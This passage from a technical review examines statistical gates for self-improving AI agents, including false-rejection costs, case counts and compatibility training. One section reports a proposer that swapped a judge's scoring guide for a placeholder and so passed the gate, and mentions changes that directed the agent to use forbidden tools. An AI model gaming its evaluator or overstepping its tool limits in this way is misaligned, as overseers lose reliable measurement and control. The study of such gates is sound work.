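Hu and Tang found that proposed rewrites soon become harmful on average. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into 50 types, every first rewrite improved a one-sentence instruction in most settings. Across all tasks, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, and on average they lost between 0.2 and 13.5 points.

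Their pilot runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC show how much this changes the threshold. The later rewrites had an average effect of −9.4 points and a standard deviation of 7.1. With a typical amount of noise (a variance of 0.15 per case), the threshold is about 17 points on 16 cases and 1 point on 256. For first rewrites, the average effect was +5.6 points and the threshold on 16 cases is about −7, so the rule would accept a candidate that measured slightly worse than the incumbent. A fixed 5% test would require about 16 points in both situations, which is nearly right for later rewrites and far too strict for the first. (The gates in the study also required a positive measured gain.)

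### What happened over whole runs

Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study, fixing the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for TREC, GSM8K (grade-school maths) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories). Each run had 20 rounds with four candidates per round, and the gate used the same selection cases throughout. They did eight runs for each combination of setting, rule and number of cases.

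The comparison included the greedy gate and three others. One applied McNemar's test at the 5% level. Select-then-confirm chose the best candidate on half the cases and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The Bayes gate used the model's posterior estimates, with a prior from separate pilot runs. The table shows the average final gain on 600 held-out cases, in percentage points, when each gate had 16 selection cases.

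| Setting | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |
| Harmful / accepted updates, all settings | 19 / 69 | 0 / 3 | 5 / 31 | 15 / 50 |

None of the rules beat greedy acceptance overall. The Bayes gate ended 2.1 points behind on average (p = 0.06) and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind (p = 0.19). Neither difference is conclusive, but the 95% interval for the Bayes gate runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, so any improvement is likely to be tiny. McNemar's test scored 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than greedy acceptance on the two TREC settings. It accepted only three updates in 32 runs, none of them harmful.

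The trade-off changes with 64 selection cases, where McNemar's test accepted 28 updates, 5 of them harmful, and the greedy gate accepted 111, 34 of them harmful. The average final gain over the four settings was 7.7 points with McNemar's test and 9.3 with the greedy gate. An operator who cares about regressions may accept a gain 1.6 points smaller to avoid 29 harmful updates. But for some updates counted as harmful, the harm was within the measurement error of the 600 held-out cases.

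More cases helped the greedy gate too. Increasing the number from 16 to 256 raised its gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points with the larger one, but made no clear difference on GSM8K. The increase requires 16 times as many evaluations per round, though on TREC it helped more than any change of rule.

Selection scores also overstated accuracy more when there were fewer cases. With 16 reused cases, the greedy gate's final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 cases. Accuracy might still have improved, but an operator reading the log would have badly misjudged by how much.

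### Why better decisions didn't produce better runs

Strict rules did help when Hu and Tang examined decisions one at a time, with 16 fresh cases for each. The average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision raised it by 0.28 under the Bayes gate, 0.06 under McNemar's test and 0.02 under PACE. The stricter rules avoided losses mainly by accepting fewer updates. With 128 cases, the average greedy decision raised accuracy by 0.50 points, about the same as McNemar's test (0.49) and slightly more than PACE (0.43).

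Reusing the same cases throughout a run seems to make a greedy gate more cautious over time. An accepted candidate was probably lucky on those cases, and once it becomes the incumbent, later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It can block small real improvements as well as harmful updates.

An exploratory comparison is consistent with this explanation. On TREC with 64 cases, a greedy gate that drew new cases every round accepted 33 updates over three runs, while one that reused its cases accepted 16. With new cases, a larger share of the accepted updates were harmful (39% against 25%), and the final gain was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3). Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the proposer also learned from the selection cases in this experiment. Still, a gate that replaces its cases every round may need a stricter rule, because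 replacing them removes the hidden threshold.

### How the three studies fit together

The studies differ in what they changed and how they measured success.

| | SAGE | PACE | Hu and Tang, pre-registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Maths, spreadsheets, documents, questions, household tasks | Grade-school maths, science questions | Classification, grade-school maths |
| Models | Four large open models | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B |
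| Runs per setting | Not reported | 3 to 5 | 8 |
| Selection cases | Reused, number not reported | 40, reused | 16, 64 or 256, reused |
| Main outcomes | Regressions and final score | Useless updates and held-out accuracy | Held-out accuracy and overstated gains |

PACE and the pre-registered study mostly agree. In both, a strict test greatly reduced the number of useless or harmful updates without reliably raising final accuracy. PACE's clearest advantage in accuracy came when the model was very weak and had nothing to gain. Hu and Tang's exploratory runs showed a similar decline under the greedy gate on Banking77, but the pre-registered runs did not repeat it, ending only 0.6 points below the start. On TREC, where the strict test did the most harm, the gains were real but too small to prove with 16 cases.

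SAGE's results are harder to reconcile, because its final score was higher in every setting. This is possibly because its greedy baseline did more damage, breaking over a quarter of the solved cases on LiveMath and OfficeQA. Preventing such large losses could easily outweigh the missed gains. SAGE also has a weight and a cap, which Hu and Tang didn't test, and most of its advantage came before the significance test was added. The HotpotQA edit that lowered the score by 6.2 points shows that SkillOpt's greedy gate can do serious harm on other tasks too, and a 5% test would almost certainly have rejected a gain of 0.8 points.

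The pre-registered study gives better evidence on whether a test raises final accuracy, because it has repeated runs and a large held-out set. It covers only short instructions, small models and tasks without tools, so its results may not carry over to an agent that edits long skills or its own code. A test looks most useful where bad updates are very harmful and there are enough cases for the gate to detect a good one. An operator with only 16 cases would do better to collect more before making the test stricter.

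### Checking the total gain

An operator can check any gate's overall effect by testing on cases the gate has never used. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the instruction in use after 19 rounds on 64 such cases. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a run with 16 selection cases used to score its candidates. The check removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

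An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in those runs. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred cases. The same problem appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, which started from an instruction that already worked well. In the four runs originally planned for each task, the greedy gate with 16 cases reported average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but accuracy on the held-out cases fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77.

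## What a gate costs in lost gains, compute and delay

Even a gate that never makes a mistake has a cost, because good updates wait for their test results and someone pays for the test runs. A gate that does make mistakes also blocks real gains. An operator can estimate the cost in four parts:

| Part of the cost | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Good updates vetoed | Run a random sample of rejected candidates on held-out cases |
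| Good updates delayed | Multiply the waiting time by the update's gain and the number of tasks handled per day |
| Evaluation compute | Log the tokens or machine hours of every test run, including runs for rejected candidates |
| People's time | Log the hours spent writing cases, correcting labels, reviewing updates and investigating rejections |

Vetoes and delays can both be measured in lost successes. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and an update would raise its success rate by 2 percentage points. Each day of delay then loses 20 successes. If the gate vetoes the update and the proposer finds an equally good one 30 days later, the veto loses 600. If the proposer never finds another, the loss of 20 a day continues for as long as the agent is in use.

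Delay also slows the search, since every proposal written while an update is being checked builds on the old version. Running test cases in parallel helps, but it doesn't shorten checks made during live work, which are the main source of delay in Tayebati and colleagues' system.

### How many cases a small gain needs

The compute bill depends mostly on how small a gain the gate has to detect. For McNemar's test, the number of paired cases is approximately:

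n = (1.645 × √q + 0.842 × √(q − d²))² / d²

Here d is the true gain (fixes minus breaks, as a share of all cases) and q is the share of discordant cases (fixes plus breaks). The constant 1.645 sets the one-sided 5% level, and 0.842 gives the gate an 80% chance of accepting the update. For small gains the formula simplifies to n ≈ 6.2 × q / d².

If an update fixes 6% of cases and breaks 4%, then 10% of cases are discordant and the true gain is 2 points. The gate then needs about 1,540 paired cases.

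| True gain | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 190 | 380 | 770 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,540 | 3,090 |
| 1 point | 3,090 | 6,180 | 12,360 |

Halving the gain that the gate must detect quadruples the number of cases needed, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Each pair needs a run of both versions, so 1,540 pairs require 3,080 runs, about three days of the example agent's ordinary work. Reusing stored results for the incumbent halves the number of runs, but any good or bad luck in those results then affects every candidate's comparison.

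Doubling the discordant share, meaning the share of cases that only one of the two versions passes, doubles the number of cases needed to detect a given gain. Noisy agents therefore need more cases. GPT-5 mini's result flips on 17.3% of cases between identical runs, and at that rate detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,700 cases. If the gain consists only of fixes and noise adds no other flips, about 340 cases are enough.

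Even a cleverer test needs a minimum number of candidate runs. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit for any procedure, including one that picks its own test tasks and stops early. In the worst case, for a fixed failure rate, the expected number of candidate runs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the incumbent's average score and a perfect one. Raising the incumbent's score from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the limit. The constant in the proof is tiny, so the limit is useful for judging how the number of runs grows but not for deciding how many to budget.

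### Measuring what the gate vetoed

An operator can measure false rejections by testing a random sample of rejected candidates on held-out cases, each against the incumbent it failed to replace. The sample has to be random because near misses are more likely to be good than typical rejections, so testing only those would overstate the false-rejection rate.

Suppose a gate accepts 40 of 200 proposals, and held-out tests show that 30 of the 40 were good. The operator audits 20 of the 160 rejected proposals and finds 5 good ones, which suggests that the gate rejected about 40 good updates. The estimated false rejection rate is 40/(40 + 30), or 57%. With only 20 audits, the number of good updates rejected could plausibly be from 14 to 79.

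Judging each rejected candidate separately would take hundreds or thousands of cases. Estimating their average effect takes fewer cases per candidate, because the operator can spread the cases over many of them. Twenty candidates with 75 cases each need 1,500 pairs. If the average effect is clearly positive, accepting all of them would probably have been better than rejecting them all.

Cai and colleagues ran an audit like this on data-science programming problems. An agent proposed 288 changes to its harness. The gate tested the working ones on 48 tasks, and only two passed. The researchers then tested the candidates, including the rejected ones, on 56 other tasks with three fresh runs each. To meet their target, a change had to improve failed tasks enough to add at least 5 points to the overall score, and its average effect on tasks that had worked could be at most 50 points, up or down.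 About 95 candidates met this target, between 26% and 39% depending on how the agent generated them.

The 93 vetoed updates were not necessarily all good, because a candidate can meet the target and still do harm overall, and many of the 95 may have met it by luck. Only three rejected candidates met it with statistical confidence, and further runs confirmed one of them, with an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. The gate had estimated this candidate's improvement on failed tasks at 14.6 points but rejected it because the lower confidence limit was 3.8, below the required 5.

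### When many vetoes cost little

An agent can get nearly all the available gain even when its gate rejects most good updates. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with two models. They ran each gate five times in each setting, with 30 proposed updates per run. The gates were the greedy gate, PACE, two versions of SGM, and their own gate, TRUST. SGM limits the chance of even one false acceptance in a whole run. TRUST limits the expected share of seriously harmful updates among those it accepts. The table shows averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

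| Gate | Final gain | Share of improving candidates accepted | Share of accepted updates that didn't improve the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 51% | 46% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 8% | 1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 14% | 3% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0.6% | 0% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% | 0% |

PACE rejected about 92% of the improving candidates but finished only 1.2 points behind the greedy gate. Several things could explain this. Many proposals probably repaired the same failures, so accepting one made others unnecessary. Larger gains are also easier to detect, and the greedy gate lost some of its gains to harmful updates. Some "improving" candidates may have beaten the incumbent only by chance, since the test set had only 300 cases.

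The false rejection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of cost, and operators should compare final performance too. Strict gates do more harm when improvements are small, as with the planted gain that PACE only partly captured, or when the proposer rarely finds any. In the most extreme case, one of the two SGM gates accepted none of 900 proposals and the other accepted three, so the operator would have paid for the whole evaluation and gained almost nothing.

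### A gate that mostly vetoed noise

In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept testing candidate patches after the gate had rejected them. Their system, Recuris, gives an agent a memory that holds reusable skills and tracks unfinished goals. A second agent reads records of failed tasks and proposes patches to the memory, while the model's weights stay fixed.

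The main experiment used 114 customer-service tasks from an online shop. The proposer learned from 16 of them, the gate tested patches on 12, and the other 86 were held out. The agent attempted each task four times. To pass, a patch had to fix the failures it was written for without causing too much regression on the gate's tasks.

Of the tasks that the agent had solved in all four attempts, accepted updates broke 4 of 42 (9.5%), and none of those four failed every time. An unchanged agent broke 25.9% when rerun. The updates may have made the agent more reliable, but the lower rate could also come from selection, because the gate chose these updates using the same tasks and would have favoured those with lucky runs. Rejected candidates broke tasks about as often as the unchanged agent did, so most of the apparent regressions were probably noise.

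The gate rejected 18 candidates. None had a measured effect clearly different from zero, and 17 had effects within roughly 12 points of zero, which is how much two runs of an unchanged agent can differ. Three of the 18 later showed clear gains on the held-out tasks.

In one run, the gate measured a change of −2.1 points for the first patch and +6.2 for the second, and rejected both. On the 86 held-out tasks, the patches scored 9.0 and 11.9 points higher than the starting memory. The confidence interval for the second patch on the gate's 12 tasks was −8.3 to +22.9 points. With an interval that wide, a gate that requires the lower end to be above zero would accept a true 12-point gain only about a third of the time.

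Yu and colleagues also ran the system without letting the regression check reject patches, but recorded what it would have decided. Patches still had to repair the failures they were meant to fix. The check would have rejected two of the three patches, which it scored at −10.4 and −6.2 points. The predicted harm did not appear on the held-out tasks, where the agent scored between 14.5 and 18.0 points above its starting level after each of the three patches.

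Since the three results are only 3.5 points apart, the first patch must have supplied most of the gain. Vetoing it could have lost nearly all of the gain, while vetoing either later patch would have made little difference. The improvement lost to a gate with only a few test cases is therefore largest at the start, when the agent has the most to gain.

The result covers three updates in a single run that started with no stored skills. The risk is probably higher over a longer series of updates, because Hu and Tang found that later rewrites were usually harmful even where the first ones helped. Accepted patches in the gated runs also added 51 skills and removed none, so a memory without a gate would probably fill up faster. In the one gated run that accepted patches, the gain peaked at 17.4 points after two rounds and ended at 9.3. That fall is slightly more than noise would usually produce,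 so the gate may have both blocked good patches and let in a bad one.

For the first few updates to an easily reversible harness, an operator with a dozen test cases could reasonably accept any patch that fixes the problem it targets. They should keep the old versions and compare them on a larger held-out set every few updates. This approach wouldn't be safe for updates that could weaken safety behaviour, since the study measured only task success.

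### Choosing tests the update is likely to fail

A gate can also get more evidence from the same number of runs by choosing its tests to suit each update. *When Should Agents Remember?* does this with a method called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution. Each proposed lesson states when it applies, what the agent should do, what effect to expect and how to check it. By default, the gate runs three kinds of test:

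- 8 cases where the lesson should help
- 16 cases meant to refute it, such as requests that look similar but need different behaviour
- 16 cases that the agent already solves

The average gain must be at least 3 points and the average loss on solved cases at most 1 point. The lesson may fail at most 5% of the refuting cases, so with 16 cases it may not fail any.

In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had enough gain to pass but did not meet its other limits. These 101 failed 22.8% of the refuting cases, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. A large difference is expected because the gate selects on this failure rate, but a gate that checked only gain would have accepted all 101.

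The researchers then varied the thresholds and test budgets to compare this targeted gate with alternatives. At its best settings, the targeted gate gave average gains of 9 to 12 points, and 2.5% to 4.5% of the updates it accepted were harmful on held-out cases. It typically needed 20 to 40 verifier calls (automatic checks of a result) per candidate. A target-only gate, which checks only whether the lesson helps where it should, often had a harmful share of more than 8% to 15% at similar gains. A conservative gate did little harm but gave much smaller gains. An exhaustive gate used far more verifier calls, but it reduced harm only slightly in a few settings and added little or no gain.

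These are the best results from a search over many settings, so an operator who has to choose settings in advance should expect worse results. Much of the advantage probably comes from the choice of tests. With eight tests per update, the targeted gate caught about twice as many harmful updates as one that picked tests at random.

The researchers also removed parts of the gate one at a time.

| Version of the gate | Gain on target cases | Harmful share of accepted updates | Web task success | App task completion |
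|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 12.9 points | 3.6% | 39.8% | 78.8% |
| No refuting cases | 11.7 points | 10.6% | 37.4% | 75.8% |
| No solved cases | 12.2 points | 8.1% | 38.2% | 76.9% |
| No second chance for lessons that are too broad | 10.6 points | 4.4% | 37.1% | 75.4% |
| Language model as judge instead of automatic checks | 10.1 points | 9.4% | 36.7% | 74.1% |

Removing either safety check lowered task performance, so in this study the checks seem to have prevented larger losses than the gains they blocked. Some of the differences are small, and the results are averages of only three runs.

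A second chance lets the system keep the useful part of a lesson, which a plain veto would discard along with the harmful part. The gate at first rejected the calendar lesson as too broad after it failed 3 of its 16 refuting cases. The system then narrowed the lesson to requests to change the time of exactly one existing event, and it passed all 16. The narrower lesson gained 7.6 points instead of 10.4, so the revision kept nearly three quarters of the gain that a veto would have lost.

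### Running cheap checks first

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports the tokens used in one round of updating an agent that edits commercial contracts. Diagnosing the failures, writing a change and reviewing its text took about 15,000 tokens. Running the 100-case test suite took about 45 million, or 450,000 per case. The round lasted 14 minutes, most of which went to evaluation. At the same rate, testing a candidate on 1,540 cases would use about 700 million tokens, not counting any runs of the incumbent.

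These figures come from a single round, and the ratio will be smaller for agents with shorter tasks. But where evaluation costs 3,000 times as much as proposing, asking for more proposals is only cheap if the gate can discard most of the bad ones before a full test. Wahi's gate has three stages:

1. **Mechanical checks.** Simple code counts the edits and examples, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still has the required output format. This costs almost nothing.
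2. **Review by a language model.** A model reads the change and judges whether it is general, clear and workable, using roughly 10,000 tokens.
3. **Full evaluation.** The system runs the test suite and reverts the change if the pass rate falls, using tens of millions of tokens.

If the checks are independent, starting with the lowest ratio of compute to probability of rejection minimizes expected compute. A 10,000-token review saves at least as many tokens as it uses if it stops one bad proposal in 4,500 from reaching a 45-million-token evaluation. This counts only tokens, not the gains lost when the reviewer rejects good proposals, which could be large if that happens often.

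Over about 50 rounds, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Three changes told the agent to use tools it shouldn't, and two added too many examples. Simple code can detect all five. Six other changes passed the mechanical checks and the review but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Checks that take little compute therefore reduce the number of full evaluations but can't replace them.

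The two rejections for too many examples were avoidable, because the proposer's instructions allowed three examples per change while the gate allowed one. Giving the proposer the same limits as the gate has no drawback and prevents this kind of false rejection. Returning a rejected change with the reason, as Jiang and colleagues' system does, can also let the proposer fix a minor fault in a good idea. Wahi warns that repeated attempts may teach the proposer to satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the agent, and limits attempts to three.

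Compute spent on updates could instead be spent on retrying tasks. On 87 command-line tasks, Yu and colleagues raised the number solved from 28 to 51 by allowing four attempts instead of one, with no change to the agent's memory. When the agent could also write new skills between attempts, it solved 53, and the difference of two tasks could be chance. Retrying requires a reliable way to tell when an attempt has succeeded, but where one exists, retrying may be a better use of compute than testing more updates.

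### Where people's time goes

Of the resources a gate uses, people's time is often the hardest to reduce, because test cases need trustworthy answers. For a code-quality benchmark of 54 code directories, Wahi had senior engineers score 15 and settle their disagreements. A model calibrated on those scores then labelled the other 39, because otherwise there would have been no benchmark. This saved many hours of expert work, but the results depend partly on the same kind of model judgement that they are meant to check.

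Wahi also describes a failure that only a person noticed, in which a proposer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, and the test program recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for each one. Those default scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's scores were, so the gate accepted the change. An automatic check for missing scores would have caught it with almost no extra work, leaving people free to look for problems that no check covers yet.

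Human review should usually come after the automatic tests. At ten minutes per proposal, reviewing all 380 proposals in the falsification study would take about 63 hours, while reviewing only the 104 that passed would take about 17. Also reviewing a random sample of 20 rejected proposals would add just over three hours and help the operator find tests that reject good updates.

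## Producing updates that break less

A gate needs fewer test cases when candidate updates change fewer answers. For an update that gains 2 points, halving the discordant share from 10% to 5% cuts the paired cases needed from about 1,540 to 770. It also raises the break-even weight from 1.5 to 2.3 fixes per break, so a gate that counts each break as two fixes would accept the update instead of rejecting it.

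Researchers developed most methods for producing updates that break less between 2020 and 2024, using image classifiers and small language models. Many require access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a model from another company can only use the ones that work outside the model, such as choosing between old and new answers or restricting edits to the harness.

### Copying the incumbent where it was right

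Yan and colleagues found that changing only the random seed causes regressions, then tested ways to reduce them. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, twice on the same ImageNet photographs. The two models were almost equally accurate, but on 6.44% of all images, the first was right and the second was wrong. Bansal and colleagues' penalty, which gives those images extra weight in training, only reduced the rate to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the penalty raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%.

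Positive-Congruent Training has the new model imitate the old one's outputs as well as learn the correct labels. Its main method, focal distillation, handles each training image as follows:

1. The old model and the new model each give every possible label a raw score, called a logit. The old model's weights stay fixed.
2. The training program computes the ordinary loss, which is lower when the new model gives the correct label a higher probability.
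3. It adds a penalty for the distance between the two models' logits. The penalty has a larger weight if the old model was right.
4. It adjusts the new model's weights to reduce the total.

loss = ordinary loss + (α + β × R) × ½ × (distance between logits)²

R is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The base weight α applies to every image, and β adds weight where the old model was right. With α at 1 and β at 5, imitation counts six times as much on those images as on the rest.

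| α | β | What the new model imitates | Negative flip rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| 0 | 1 | Only the old model's correct cases | 5.25% | 31.52% |
| 1 | 0 | All cases equally | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| 1 | 5 | All cases, with extra weight on correct ones | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| 1 | 20 | All cases, with far more weight on correct ones | 6.94% | 33.55% |

Training the new model to imitate the old one only on cases the old one got right did little to reduce regressions. Yan and colleagues argue that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the cases before it can reproduce the correct behaviour. Putting too much weight on the correct cases was worse than not imitating the old model.

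At the best setting, accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, but the update in this test had no accuracy gain to reduce. When a larger model, ResNet-50, replaced ResNet-18, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 4.89% to 2.92%, but it also cut the accuracy gain from 4.39 points to 3.71. It prevented breaks on 1.97% of images and lost fixes on 2.65%, so it was worthwhile only if a break does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a fix does good. It would hardly have reduced the testing needed, from about 450 cases to 430, because a smaller gain is harder to detect.

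Focal distillation also helps less when an update adds new categories. When the old model was trained on 500 object categories and the new one on 1,000, the negative flip rate on the original 500 fell only from 8.05% to 7.37%.

### Averaging several training runs

Training runs differ partly by chance, and averaging many runs removes some of that difference. Yan and colleagues built two ensembles of 16 ResNet-18 models each, averaging the members' logits on each image. When one ensemble replaced the other, only 1.70% of images went from right to wrong, although the two shared only their architecture and training data. The error rate was also lower, at about 26%. Larger ensembles kept reducing these flips after accuracy had levelled off, so better accuracy can't fully explain the reduction.

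Every answer takes 16 times as much compute. The incumbent must also already be an ensemble, which makes this method hard to adopt partway through a series of updates.

*ELODI* (2022) moves most of that computation into training. It trains a single model to behave like an ensemble, so only one model has to run in use. The loss penalises changes in the logits but, unlike ordinary distillation, doesn't force them to match exactly, which leaves the new model some freedom to improve. The study also found that many of the flips an ensemble removes are cases where the logits differ widely between models, and that the removed flips are typically not close calls between two labels. A gate that looked for likely regressions only among low-confidence answers could miss these.

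### A compatibility adapter for language models

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, adapted distillation to language models. Companies often specialise a general model for a task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. An adapter made for one base model doesn't work properly on the next, so the company has to train a new one, and the resulting task model breaks cases that used to work. The method adds a third adapter:

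1. Train one adapter on the old base model and another on the new base model, using the same task data.
2. Copy the new adapter to make a compatibility adapter, and continue training the copy.
3. At each token (a word or part of a word), check whether the model with the compatibility adapter predicts the correct one. If it does, pull its output probabilities towards those of the new task model. If it doesn't, pull them towards those of the old one.

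loss per token = m × KL(old, compatible) + (1 − m) × KL(new, compatible)

Here m is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The company then deploys the new base model with only the compatibility adapter, so running costs don't rise.

The best result came from updating Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. The negative flip rate fell by 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. The relative rate, which adjusts for accuracy, fell by only about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. The discordant share hardly changed (20.7% before, 19.0% after) because the adapter added fixes while removing breaks. This update would have passed a gate much more easily, mainly because its accuracy gain was larger.

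Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the extra accuracy comes from combining the knowledge of both versions. The additional training could also have contributed. They compared several rules for choosing which model to imitate, but every variant used the old model, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The method can lower the new model's accuracy when the old model is much weaker. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of grade-school maths problems and Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%. The compatibility adapter reduced Phi 1.5's score to 27.0% and barely changed the negative flip rate, from 2.01% to 1.97%. The method works best when the two versions are about equally accurate, which is common in a series of small updates. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that change the model's vocabulary, such as the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

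### Moving the weights only part of the way

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, used a simpler method. They continued training the incumbent on the old and new data together, then took a weighted average of the two versions:

merged weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

An α of 1 gives the incumbent and an α of 0 gives the newly trained model. The researchers tested this on RoBERTa, a language model they trained to classify requests to a voice assistant (the MASSIVE dataset) and messages from bank customers (Banking77). Each update added training examples. The table shows averages over ten runs, with negative flips as a share of all cases.

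| Method | MASSIVE accuracy | MASSIVE flips | Banking77 accuracy | Banking77 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 81.8% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Retrain from the original pretrained model | 83.4% | 3.3% | 86.2% | 3.0% |
| Continue from the incumbent | 83.2% | 2.8% | 86.3% | 1.6% |
| Distillation | 83.5% | 1.5% | 85.8% | 1.5% |
| Penalty on important weights | 83.3% | 1.6% | 86.1% | 1.2% |
| Interpolation | 83.4% | 1.4% | 85.5% | 0.8% |
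| Interpolation, four new models averaged | 83.6% | 0.9% | 85.4% | 0.6% |

On Banking77, starting training from the incumbent nearly halved the flips without reducing accuracy. On MASSIVE, interpolation had the same 1.6-point gain as full retraining but about half as many discordant cases (4.4% instead of 8.2%), which reduces the number of cases a gate needs from about 1,980 to 1,060. On Banking77, interpolation gained 0.8 points less than continuing from the incumbent. Because of that smaller gain, interpolation doesn't reduce the number of cases a gate would need, which is about 360 with it and 340 without.

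If the gate rejects a candidate, the operator can produce a more cautious version by changing α, without retraining. But each value of α gives a new candidate, so the operator should choose α using cases that the gate doesn't use. Schumann and colleagues chose it using their development data.

Interpolation also needs the two models' weights to be close. The model retrained from the original pretrained weights was three times as far from the incumbent as the model trained further from the incumbent, and most mixtures of the retrained model and the incumbent were inaccurate. The method therefore suits successive updates of one model, not a change of base model. It also works poorly when the update adds new categories. The incumbent was not trained on them, so accuracy on them quickly falls to zero once its weights dominate the mixture. In a test with news articles, where the update added a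 fourth topic to three existing ones, no mixture that kept the target accuracy had fewer flips than full retraining.

### Replay, weight penalties and loss of plasticity

Replay, a common method in continual learning, mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data so that the model doesn't forget those tasks. It can prevent a collapse in average accuracy, but it doesn't stop individual cases from flipping. Schumann and colleagues used the most complete form of replay, training every updated model on all of the old examples, and still found negative flip rates of 1.6% to 3.3% in the tests above. A gate's checks should therefore be just as strict when the training included old data.

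Another method is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in 2017, estimates a weight's importance from how strongly small changes to it affect the probability of the correct answer on old data. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = strength × sum over all weights of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

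The penalty lets unimportant weights change freely to learn new material. In Schumann and colleagues' tests, it reduced flips almost as much as interpolation and kept slightly more accuracy on Banking77. However, it nearly doubled the training time, and changing its strength requires retraining.

A stricter option is to keep separate weights for each task, such as one adapter per task. Training on one task then can't overwrite what the agent learned for another, but tasks also can't benefit from each other's training, and the system needs a reliable way to choose the right adapter.

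Loss of plasticity is the opposite failure to forgetting. After many updates, a network can learn little from data that a fresh network would learn easily. One cause is that some units stop responding to any input. Weight penalties can make the problem worse by tying each version to the last.

An operator couldn't identify this failure from the gate's log, because an agent that can no longer learn produces few regressions and few gains, as does an agent with a weak proposer. To check for it, the operator can occasionally train an early copy of the model on the same new data as the incumbent. If the early copy improves much more on the new task, the incumbent has probably lost plasticity. The training studies described here tested one update at a time, so they can't show whether methods that reduce flips also slow learning over dozens of updates.

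### Choosing between old and new answers

An operator can also keep both versions' answers and choose between them case by case. The rule that Träuble and colleagues use for stored labels requires a probability that each label is right. They build it up as new models arrive:

1. At first, treat every possible label as equally likely.
2. When a model labels an image, multiply each label's probability by how often that model gives this answer when the label is true. A labelled test set supplies these rates. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
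3. Change the stored label only if another label is now more likely by a factor larger than the cost ratio.
4. If there isn't enough compute to run the next model on every image, run it on those with the most uncertain labels.

In a simulation of 16 updates to the labels of 25,000 ImageNet photographs, accuracy started at 56.5%. Always taking the newest model's answer raised it to 79.2% but broke a correct label 24,214 times. With a cost ratio of 10, the rule broke correct labels 2,112 times, or 91% less often, and final accuracy was 77.0%, or 2.2 points lower.

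Running each new model on only 30% of the images gave 77.9% accuracy and 1,517 breaks, which was better than running it on all of them. This is probably because the calculation treats the models' errors as independent. Models trained on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes, so counting all their votes makes a wrong label look too certain.

The cautious rule lowered accuracy more on ObjectNet, whose images show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. With enough compute to recheck 10% of the images at each update, it reached 17.2% accuracy, compared with 23.7% for always taking the new answer.

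Choosing between the old and new versions' answers to a live request usually means running both. Schumann and colleagues found that averaging the two models' output probabilities reduced flips about as much as interpolating their weights, but doubled the compute needed for each answer. Sending only the riskiest requests to the old version takes less compute, but it caught at most 40% of regressions in Sheng and Lu's simulation, and those requests miss any fixes the new version would have made. Choosing between versions is even harder for agents that take actions, because an operator can't have both versions book the same flight and then compare the results.

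### Keeping robustness as well as accuracy

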